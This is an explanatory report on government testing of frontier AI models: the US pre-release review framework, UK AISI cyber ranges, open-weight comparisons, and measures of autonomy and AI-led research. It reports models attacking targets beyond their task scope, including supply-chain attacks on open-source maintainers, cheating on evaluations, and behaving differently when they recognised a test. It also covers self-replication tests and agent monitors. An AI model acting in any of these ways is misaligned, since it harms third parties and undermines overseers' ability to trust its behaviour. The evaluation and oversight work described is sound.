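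The best evidence about a particular model comes from OpenAI. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company submitted Astra for government review. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which makes it an obvious candidate for designation, but Altman's statement does not show that the NSA designated it. Neither companies nor the government have to disclose who took part or the test results.

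A search of news reports up to 4 December 2026 found no model that the government had publicly named as a covered frontier model, and no release that a company or official said had changed because of the framework. Since the threshold is classified, the government could have designated a model without the public knowing. A company could also have moved a release date or removed a feature without disclosing it.

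Two events that week could have produced such news. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA issued a joint statement about recent discoveries by AI companies that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The statement did not identify the cryptographic systems. The agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, as The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) explains. This is evidence that companies tell the agencies about important capabilities and that the agencies respond, but it does not show that the information came through the framework. The next day, members of the administration's AI task force met six companies to discuss a separate voluntary accord. The White House summary in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI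 accord on Thursday* (2026) gives dates for new internal controls and outside auditors but mentions no designation under the order.

### Who and what the order could miss

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written in July for members of Congress, gives three reasons a voluntary review could miss dangerous models. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

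There is no public sign that any of the largest American developers has refused. The exclusion of open models is a more definite gap, if Axios' sources are right. Testing before release is especially valuable for an open model because its developer cannot withdraw it afterwards. The NSA can download and test the model on the day it is released, but by then everyone else can download it too. In defence of the exclusion, a voluntary American review would do little about open models from China, and it could put American developers of open models at a disadvantage.

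UK AISI's automated tests and a closer examination by its staff would only just fit into 30 days. After a large jump in capability, UK AISI also wants outside experts to examine the model, which takes several more weeks. The window is therefore likely to be too short for the models that most need thorough testing. The agencies could partly solve this by preparing their tests in advance and by continuing to work on the model after trusted partners receive it, if the developer agrees.

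The Congressional Research Service also observed that the order does not define a covered frontier model or specify what resources the agencies will have for the benchmark. The order relies on money Congress has already appropriated. Secure computers and staff who understand both AI and network attacks are expensive, and agencies must regularly replace a benchmark as models improve. Understaffed agencies could review a model poorly even if the company volunteers it on time.

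The companies face risks as well. Storing details of several companies' most capable models in government systems would create an attractive target for spies. The reported rules on storage and access logs seem meant to reduce that danger. The Congressional Research Service added that participants might face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the company's own test results. Such questions would help a government work out why a model behaves as it does, but they may also make some companies reluctant to join.

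### The NSA as author and judge of the test

In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Because no outside experts are involved, nobody can catch the agency's mistakes, such as a badly chosen threshold that could miss a dangerous model or include a harmless one.

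The NSA is also a likely user of the models that it judges. It protects government networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that is good at finding zero-days is useful for both. On 5 June Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. It also told them to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI technology, which could include joint testing. The NSA's interest in using the models doesn't mean that it would judge them badly, and its experience of attacking networks gives it an advantage over testers who lack it. However, less than three weeks after the memorandum, parts of the agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White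 House imposes limits*).

The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and contracts with the department, and they do not depend on money from the AI companies. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation admits that another layer of assessment takes time and money but thinks both are manageable.

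This would be an improvement, but the centres would be only partly independent, because they depend on the Defense Department for much of their work and the NSA belongs to that department. They would find it easier to resist pressure from a company than to tell the NSA that its threshold was wrong. Representative Lori Trahan argued instead for putting a civilian agency in charge (Fortune, 2026). That would separate the testing from the NSA's intelligence work, but the civilian agency would still need the NSA's knowledge of how real attackers operate.

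### The case for secrecy and speed

The government has good reasons to classify the benchmark. A developer that knew the tasks and the threshold could train a model to score just under it and avoid designation. Disclosing the tasks might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows how to exploit and which it cannot yet defend against. Companies will be more willing to hand over an unreleased model if they trust the government to keep it confidential.

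A short, voluntary review is less likely to hold back American companies, which compete with each other and with foreign developers. A long review would also keep a powerful model from people who want to use it to repair their systems, while attackers could use a similar model from elsewhere before the NSA finished. TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) reported that Victoria Espinel, who heads the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach" and the priority it gives to critical infrastructure.

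The framework has critics on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules for advanced AI, said that if only technology companies know what is in the rulebook, "it doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who opposes heavy regulation, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime". His fear is reasonable, since a company with government contracts may not feel free to refuse a White House request. But there is no publicly known case of officials punishing a company for staying out of the framework.

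On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called it "an important step forward" and proposed a stricter system, with mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder noted that such a requirement would favour large, well-funded companies. That is a reason to examine OpenAI's proposal carefully, but the present arrangement also favours these companies, because they commented on the draft and attended the briefing.

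The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller reform, in which NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A rural hospital or a water company could then find out whether it qualifies without learning anything about how the NSA tests a model.

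## What government cyberattack tests found

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI model to complete The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of an attack on a small company's network. By December, two OpenAI models had breached a much better protected network in every run they finished. UK AISI's results are the fullest public account of what government testers learn from the models companies share with them, since CAISI publishes few of its own results.

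Testing a model on a simulated network comes closest to a real attack, but the network can take months to build, so testers also use short puzzles and exploit-writing benchmarks. These are less realistic, but there are many more of them, so a model's average score depends less on luck.

### Puzzles and exploit-writing tests

AISI's 96 puzzles cover skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its source code). The institute uses 70 of them to compare new models with old ones. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, 18 of the 70 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. A model gets five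 attempts at each puzzle and can use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt.

By the end of April 2026, the best models could solve most of AISI's hardest puzzles, those rated expert. Digital Today reported that GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on these puzzles and Mythos Preview 68.6%. GPT-5.5 finished one reverse-engineering puzzle in 10 minutes and 22 seconds that might take a human expert about 12 hours. The 2.8-point gap between the two models is too small to rank them, and would be even on a larger set. Only eight of the 70 puzzles are rated expert, so one extra success would raise a model's expert score by 12.5 points.

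UK AISI also tracks progress by the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. In May 2026, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newest models were ahead of that trend. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's time horizons at an 80% success rate. METR's tasks differ from AISI's, so the 4.2-month figure does not directly update the cyber estimate. Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and about sevenfold if it doubles every 4.2 months.

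Puzzles leave out much of an attacker's work. The puzzle format reveals that there is something to find, and usually roughly where. A model can also be good at each skill but fail to combine them over many hours.

Exploit-writing benchmarks go further by requiring a working attack on a piece of software. According to SecurityWeek, ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working exploits. The model doesn't have to find the vulnerabilities, which is often the hard part. OpenAI reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra, so ExploitBench can no longer show whether a later model is better.

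Irregular, a private testing company, sets harder problems on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the FrontierCyber tests. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on "Easy" challenges, from 15% to 30% on "Medium" ones and from 17% to 39% on "Hard" ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so the labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for a model. On Irregular's tests of complete attacks, which require planning and recovery from mistakes, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

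AISI also found a large gap between the same two models on a different kind of test, so the result is less likely to be due to either tester's choice of tasks. Astra's failures on the Elite challenges show that it still had limits against some real targets.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones has 32 steps, spread over about 20 machines in four sections of a network. An agent starts where an intruder would be just after gaining access, and each step makes the next one possible. AISI's experts planted the weaknesses and estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. The institute usually runs a model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run, and records how many steps it completes. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

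Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version finished 6 of 10 runs in May, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed.

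OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete The Last Ones. AISI first reported that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and later revised this to 3 of 10. Digital Watch also reported AISI's view that the recent gains were not limited to one company, since two companies' models had now reached this level. A government can learn this by giving every company's model the same test, but not from any single company's announcement.

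The step counts only partly explain how models fail. When an agent stalls at step 16, it may lack the skill that the next step requires, or it may have lost track of its plan. AISI says it is impossible to tell which from the record of steps alone. The difference matters because an attacker could fix a planning problem with better scaffolding or a few hints.

### How much ten runs can show

Ten runs are a small sample, and a model that succeeds three times might succeed once or five times if the test were repeated. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the result reasonably well. Statisticians can calculate it exactly from the binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in a fixed number of independent attempts.

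The April version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate. A model with a 7% success rate would get three or more successes in 10 attempts only 2.5% of the time, and a model with a 65% rate would get three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The May version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of about 26% to 88%.

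The newer version may well have been no better at this range, therefore. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, luck alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The difference between Mythos Preview's first result and GPT-5.5's 2 or 3 out of 10 is even less informative.

Completed attacks alone don't firmly establish even the gap between Opus 4.6 and the first Mythos Preview. If two equally good models had three successes between them in 20 runs, one model would have all three about 21% of the time. AISI had other evidence, including the puzzles, that the April 2026 models were much stronger.

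### Attacks outside the limits of the task

On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had sometimes attacked simulated targets outside the limits of its task without being asked to. The Next Web reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software to reach the people who rely on it. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the targets included maintainers of open-source software. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's filters for cyber misuse switched off.

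If AISI ran both models equally often, it would have needed at least 48 runs of each to get both percentages, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. At those counts, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so the evidence for this difference is much stronger than for the one between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

OpenAI, however, describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at "staying within its authorized scope". Both findings could be true. AISI counted completed attacks, and a more skilled model completes a larger share of the attacks it starts, so its count can rise even if it starts fewer. The companies and AISI also used different tasks, and a model can behave well in most situations but badly in one that its developer didn't think to test. A customer who gives Astra access to a network needs to know about AISI's result as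 well as the one from OpenAI, which sells the model.

Rule-breaking was already common among earlier models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that, according to AISI in July, every model it had tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its cyber evaluations. AISI defines cheating as any action a model takes to achieve the goal that is outside the scope of the task or explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests. Cheating matters less when testers want to know what a criminal could do with a model, because a criminal would not care about the rules, but it matters a great deal to a company that wants to use an agent on its own systems.

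### Zero Energy

After April, AISI needed a harder range, and it spent five months building Zero Energy with help from the American security company SpecterOps. AISI had planted weaknesses in the earlier ranges, but Zero Energy has no planted route to its goal, the scrambled password of the chief administrator at a fictional company. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC helped review the security architecture. The reviewers found no complete route to the goal, according to a summary repeated in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

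The network has separate systems of Windows accounts and permissions for the company's corporate, management and research divisions, so control of one does not automatically give control of the others. It also has single sign-on and a dedicated workstation for the most powerful accounts. Internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software monitors the machines for malicious activity.

If every model had failed on a range without a planted route, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the task was impossible. Success is much more informative, because the agent must have found a route that the designers didn't intend.

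AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced on 1 December 2026 that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11. A twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

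GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median is a better guide to a typical run than the five-hour figure that headlines emphasized.

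The models received the goal but no hints. AISI's technical report describes them forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, and it had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete Zero Energy. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) quotes an X post by AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI kept raising its forecasts of cyber capability during 2026, but the models still improved faster than it predicted.

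The exact intervals for the two ranges show what the number of runs can support:

| Model | Range | Completed runs that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 (later count) | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
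| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the lower end is about 74%, the success rate at which 12 straight successes would have a 2.5% chance of happening. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under the same conditions is therefore unlikely to be below about three in four, but the results do not show that it would succeed every time.

The gap between the Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if Sol had only three runs, the chance that all three failures among the 15 runs would be Sol's would be 1 in 455 if the models were equally good. The success rates do not show which Astra model is better, since neither failed a completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra's lower median time and cost suggest it is the stronger of the two at this task.

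The published results do not directly compare the Astra models with Mythos Preview, because they come from different ranges. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the tests show the Astra models to be far more capable than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths, which may be right. AISI says it expects to test other companies' models. Until it does, the results cannot show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google at this kind of attack.

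### The mistake in the router and other limits

AISI had intended the models to start outside the fictional company's internal network. A mistake in the router's settings let them reach internal services and the servers that manage accounts without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though they still had no login details. AISI's review missed the mistake, according to Diario TI. AISI described the actual starting point as "assumed compromise", a term for tests that begin with the intruder already partly inside.

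All 23 successful runs took place on a network with this flaw. The confidence intervals account for chance differences between runs, but not for a flaw they all share. Another hundred runs on the same network would narrow the intervals without showing how the models would do from outside, or on a company's network with a different design. One success on each of 12 different networks would be much stronger evidence.

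AISI also switched off some Windows protections because they did not work well with the software that simulated the network. These included Credential Guard, which helps protect login secrets from intruders. Its absence could matter because the goal was to recover a login secret. The machines had security updates only from before September 2026, so flaws that Microsoft or other suppliers had fixed since then might still have been open. The models could not look up those flaws during the test because AISI kept the internet off. In a separate UK AISI exercise with seven models and 122 runs, agents reached the live internet.

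The simulated company is smaller and tidier than most real ones. It has no employees using the machines, no outdated systems, and no cloud services for managing accounts, which most organisations now rely on. Some of these differences made the attack harder, because real employees make mistakes and old systems are often easy to break into. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine reported. But a real network would also contain unfamiliar systems that could confuse an agent. Taking one password is also a narrower task than stealing a company's research or stopping its factories.

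AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer can do with them. It also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might spot a dead end sooner than an agent. Because the models behaved in unfamiliar ways, AISI thought they could probably do more than it reported.

Despite these limits, AISI concluded that the findings support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. The findings fit one of the two conditions in OpenAI's framework well, since the models devised new attacks on a protected target when given only a broad goal. They provide less evidence about the other condition, which concerns zero-day exploits for real-world critical systems. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" three months earlier, so Zero Energy did not prompt that rating.

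### Open-weight models as a comparison

AISI can test an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer. CAISI has likewise evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These tests help show what a company's cooperation adds. Defenders can also use them to estimate how soon anyone will be able to run a model that matches today's best closed ones.

In the summer of 2026, AISI tested GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It looked for the closed models with the most similar results and compared release dates. On the puzzles, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

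DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the puzzles five months after Opus 4.5 was released. On the range The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models for cyberattacks even when it was new. AISI considers the range comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than puzzles. But ranges may be a better guide to what an agent can do on its own, so the shorter estimate from the puzzles could make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are for long attacks.

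AISI's tests might also underestimate the open-weight models a little, because the staff did not adapt their prompts and tools to each model. An attacker who preferred one model would have good reason to do so. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a puzzle, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

The open-weight models were much cheaper. A 100-million-token run on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. On puzzles that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per puzzle and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. The same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro gave $12.50 and $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other suppliers, so its actual costs may have differed. A low price can partly make up for low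 reliability, because an attacker can make more attempts. Seventy attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about as much as one with Opus 4.6, although they won't help if the model gets stuck at the same step every time.

Haigh used AISI's work on open-weight models to predict that open models will probably have abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027. He put the lag at four to six months, slightly shorter than AISI's published range. Adding four to seven months to Astra's release in September 2026 gives a date between January and April 2027. But AISI measured the lag against models that predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it warned that the result could not be used to predict whether open-weight developers will match the later jumps in ability. The date could be many months later if those jumps depended on methods or computing power that open-weight developers lack.

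On 23 July 2026, the British and American institutes also published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, about a week before its developer planned to release it with open weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench and includes 95% confidence intervals, which make it harder to treat a small gap between two countries' models as meaningful.

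Governments can sometimes test a model before its open-weight release. If the developer first offers it through an online service, testers can use it there like any other customer, then run further tests once the parameters are available. But the service may have safeguards that testers cannot remove, and its operator may be able to see their questions.

### What cooperation adds

Companies that cooperate give testers access to models before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released it in mid-November. The median run took more than 15 hours, so AISI must have carried out several runs at once to finish 12 in four days. This schedule left officials little time to study the results, warn anyone or ask for changes before the launch. The public learned the outcome about two weeks after the release.

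Cooperation from developers also lets testers remove safeguards from closed models. Testers could use jailbreaks instead, but then a model might fail a test only because the jailbreak had stopped working. Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards without the developer's help.

There is less public evidence about technical help from a company's own testers, who know which settings and tools bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI helped AISI by providing its Astra models without cyber safeguards, but the published accounts don't show whether its staff also advised AISI on prompts or scaffolding. Such advice would help AISI get closer to measuring each model's full ability, but it would also make AISI more dependent on the company whose claims it was checking.

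Governments can test open-weight models in ways that companies do not usually allow with closed models. Testers can examine the parameters directly and train the model further. They can also repeat a test years later on exactly the same model, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model or change it between tests. The developer of an open-weight model cannot stop a government from running an embarrassing test or publishing the result.

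AISI's testing on the Zero Energy range depends heavily on access to closed models. Its first published results, from December, cover three OpenAI models and none from Anthropic or Google. AISI could have run downloadable models without anyone's permission, but those were months behind the closed ones. Anthropic had not given the institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in September. Whatever the reason for leaving out other companies' models, readers could not learn from the results how those models would perform on the range.

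### Networks with people defending them

None of these ranges tests whether an agent can hide from people who are looking for it. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and an agent was not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines but no security operations centre (the team that watches a company's network and responds to intruders). Nobody could disconnect a machine or change a password when the agent did something suspicious.

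Haigh warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help, given the security that the NCSC commonly sees. He based this judgement on the test and on his agency's knowledge of real networks. The success rate on Zero Energy cannot be used to estimate how many companies are at risk.

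AISI noted that a criminal would also have to get past a company's safeguards and monitoring, find a way into the victim's network, and avoid or outpace the people defending it. Each obstacle reduces the chance of success, but the tests do not show by how much. However, a human attacker could take over the parts that an agent does badly.

According to Diario TI, Haigh said that attacks like those in Zero Energy would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted longer than a working day, which would give an attentive team several chances to notice it. The fastest run could have started after the staff went home and finished before they came back.

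British officials had acknowledged the general problem months before, in June 2026. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), a government account of trying frontier models in cyber defence, warned that tests in synthetic environments give only a limited understanding of what happens in real ones. DSIT is the department that runs AISI.

For the next version of Zero Energy, AISI plans to isolate parts of the network more strongly and to test agents starting from outside and from inside the network. This should show how much the router mistake helped. To learn whether an agent can beat a security team, AISI would also need people defending the network, with permission to cut the agent off.

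## What governments learn about autonomy and AI doing AI research

On AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked unsupervised for more than 15 hours. Such a model could also do other long jobs alone, so officials worry about more than hacking. The longer an agent works without supervision, the more damage it can do before anyone notices a mistake. If it could copy itself onto other computers, switching off the original would not stop the copies. And if models help develop their successors faster, new dangers could arrive before governments have finished testing for the old ones.

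AISI has published its own measurements of how well AI models complete long tasks and replicate themselves. Most of what the public knows about AI speeding up AI research comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and from METR, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's records in 2026.

### AISI's tests of self-replication and long tasks

To copy itself across the internet, a model would have to obtain its own parameters, get computers to run on, install the copy there and keep it running. AISI's RepliBench has 20 evaluations that each test one part of this process, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require or buying computing power from a cloud provider. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

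AISI ran the tests in a sealed environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as payment processors. The models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. A real attempt would have to succeed at every stage. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four stages, and any failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

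AISI built RepliBench mainly to rule out the danger that a model could replicate on its own. A model that fails the component tasks probably can't, but one that passes them all might still be unable to combine them. A score below 5% was therefore reassuring, and a score above 60% is much less so, although it doesn't show that any model could spread across the real internet.

These tests measure whether models can replicate, and AISI had no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models were underperforming on purpose. It found no stated intention to underperform, though a few models identified that they were in a test and acted differently. The search relied on what the models wrote, so it could have missed a model that hid its reasoning.

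On software tasks that would take a skilled person at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. AISI also gives models simplified AI research tasks. Tasks like these can show whether a model can do parts of a researcher's job, but not how much thousands of agents are speeding up a company's work on its next model.

AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so it does not include Claude Mythos Preview or the Astra models. These later models would probably score higher, and AISI may have unpublished results for them.

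### How METR measures a time horizon

Models soon master any one benchmark, and scores on its replacement aren't comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR dealt with this problem. METR combined tasks that take people anywhere from a second to many hours, and used the time a human expert needs as a common measure of difficulty. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer.

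On the curve, the odds of success are (h/t)^k, where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply the odds fall as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that METR also publishes an 80% horizon, taken from the same curve.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so k is about 0.58, and each doubling of task length cuts the odds by about a third. On the same curve, the model has a 95% chance of success only on tasks of about two minutes. An official who read only the five-hour figure might wrongly conclude that the model could safely work alone for that long.

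METR's estimates become less certain as models improve. The upper limit for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from having so little test data. In January 2026 it increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But when a model completes nearly every task, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, and that length may exceed the longest tasks. METR could therefore say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Harder tasks would help, but they are slow to prepare because someone has to work out how long a person would take to do a job that might last days.

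Better tasks still wouldn't be enough to answer the question about AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up work inside a company.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI working with no person involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic rated 26% of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February, and no area it measured had reached AL5.

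Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If the models overestimated Claude's share in both months, the 26% would be too high, but the rise since February could still be real.

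Readers can infer little about speed from the 26% figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which the slower parts of a process limit the overall gain from speeding up one part. If the 26% took no time and the other 74% went at its old pace, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). In practice, AI also helps with most of the remaining work, so nobody can calculate the overall speedup from the index.

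The same release includes figures that might be more useful to a government. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in the month. How worrying this is depends on what the agents were trying to do, which the total doesn't show. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated checks, and people looked at about 50.

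In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI based its announcement on its own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

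OpenAI's announcement describes how hard a task its system can do, while Anthropic's index measures how much of Anthropic's work AI leads. A company could have an excellent automated intern and rarely use it, or let AI lead a quarter of its work but only in short, routine tasks. Neither company's figure shows how much of its rival's research AI leads or how long a task its rival's system can handle.

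Anthropic's safety policy depends on whether AI-assisted research has doubled the pace at which capabilities improve. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling due to AI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the estimate then was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

Seven weeks later, the company's position had changed. In a prospectus amendment of 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, in its system card for Mythos 5.2, it had said that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model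 and the amendment is about the company's future research. An official who read only the system card would have missed the statement about future research, which was the more important of the two.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Between the Opus 5.5 card and the November filing, METR published the most detailed outside check so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied Anthropic's data and held about 15 interviews from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw figures on computing power, records of how Anthropic's staff used AI, and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not test those models.

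METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

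That interval understates the real uncertainty because, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later gain.

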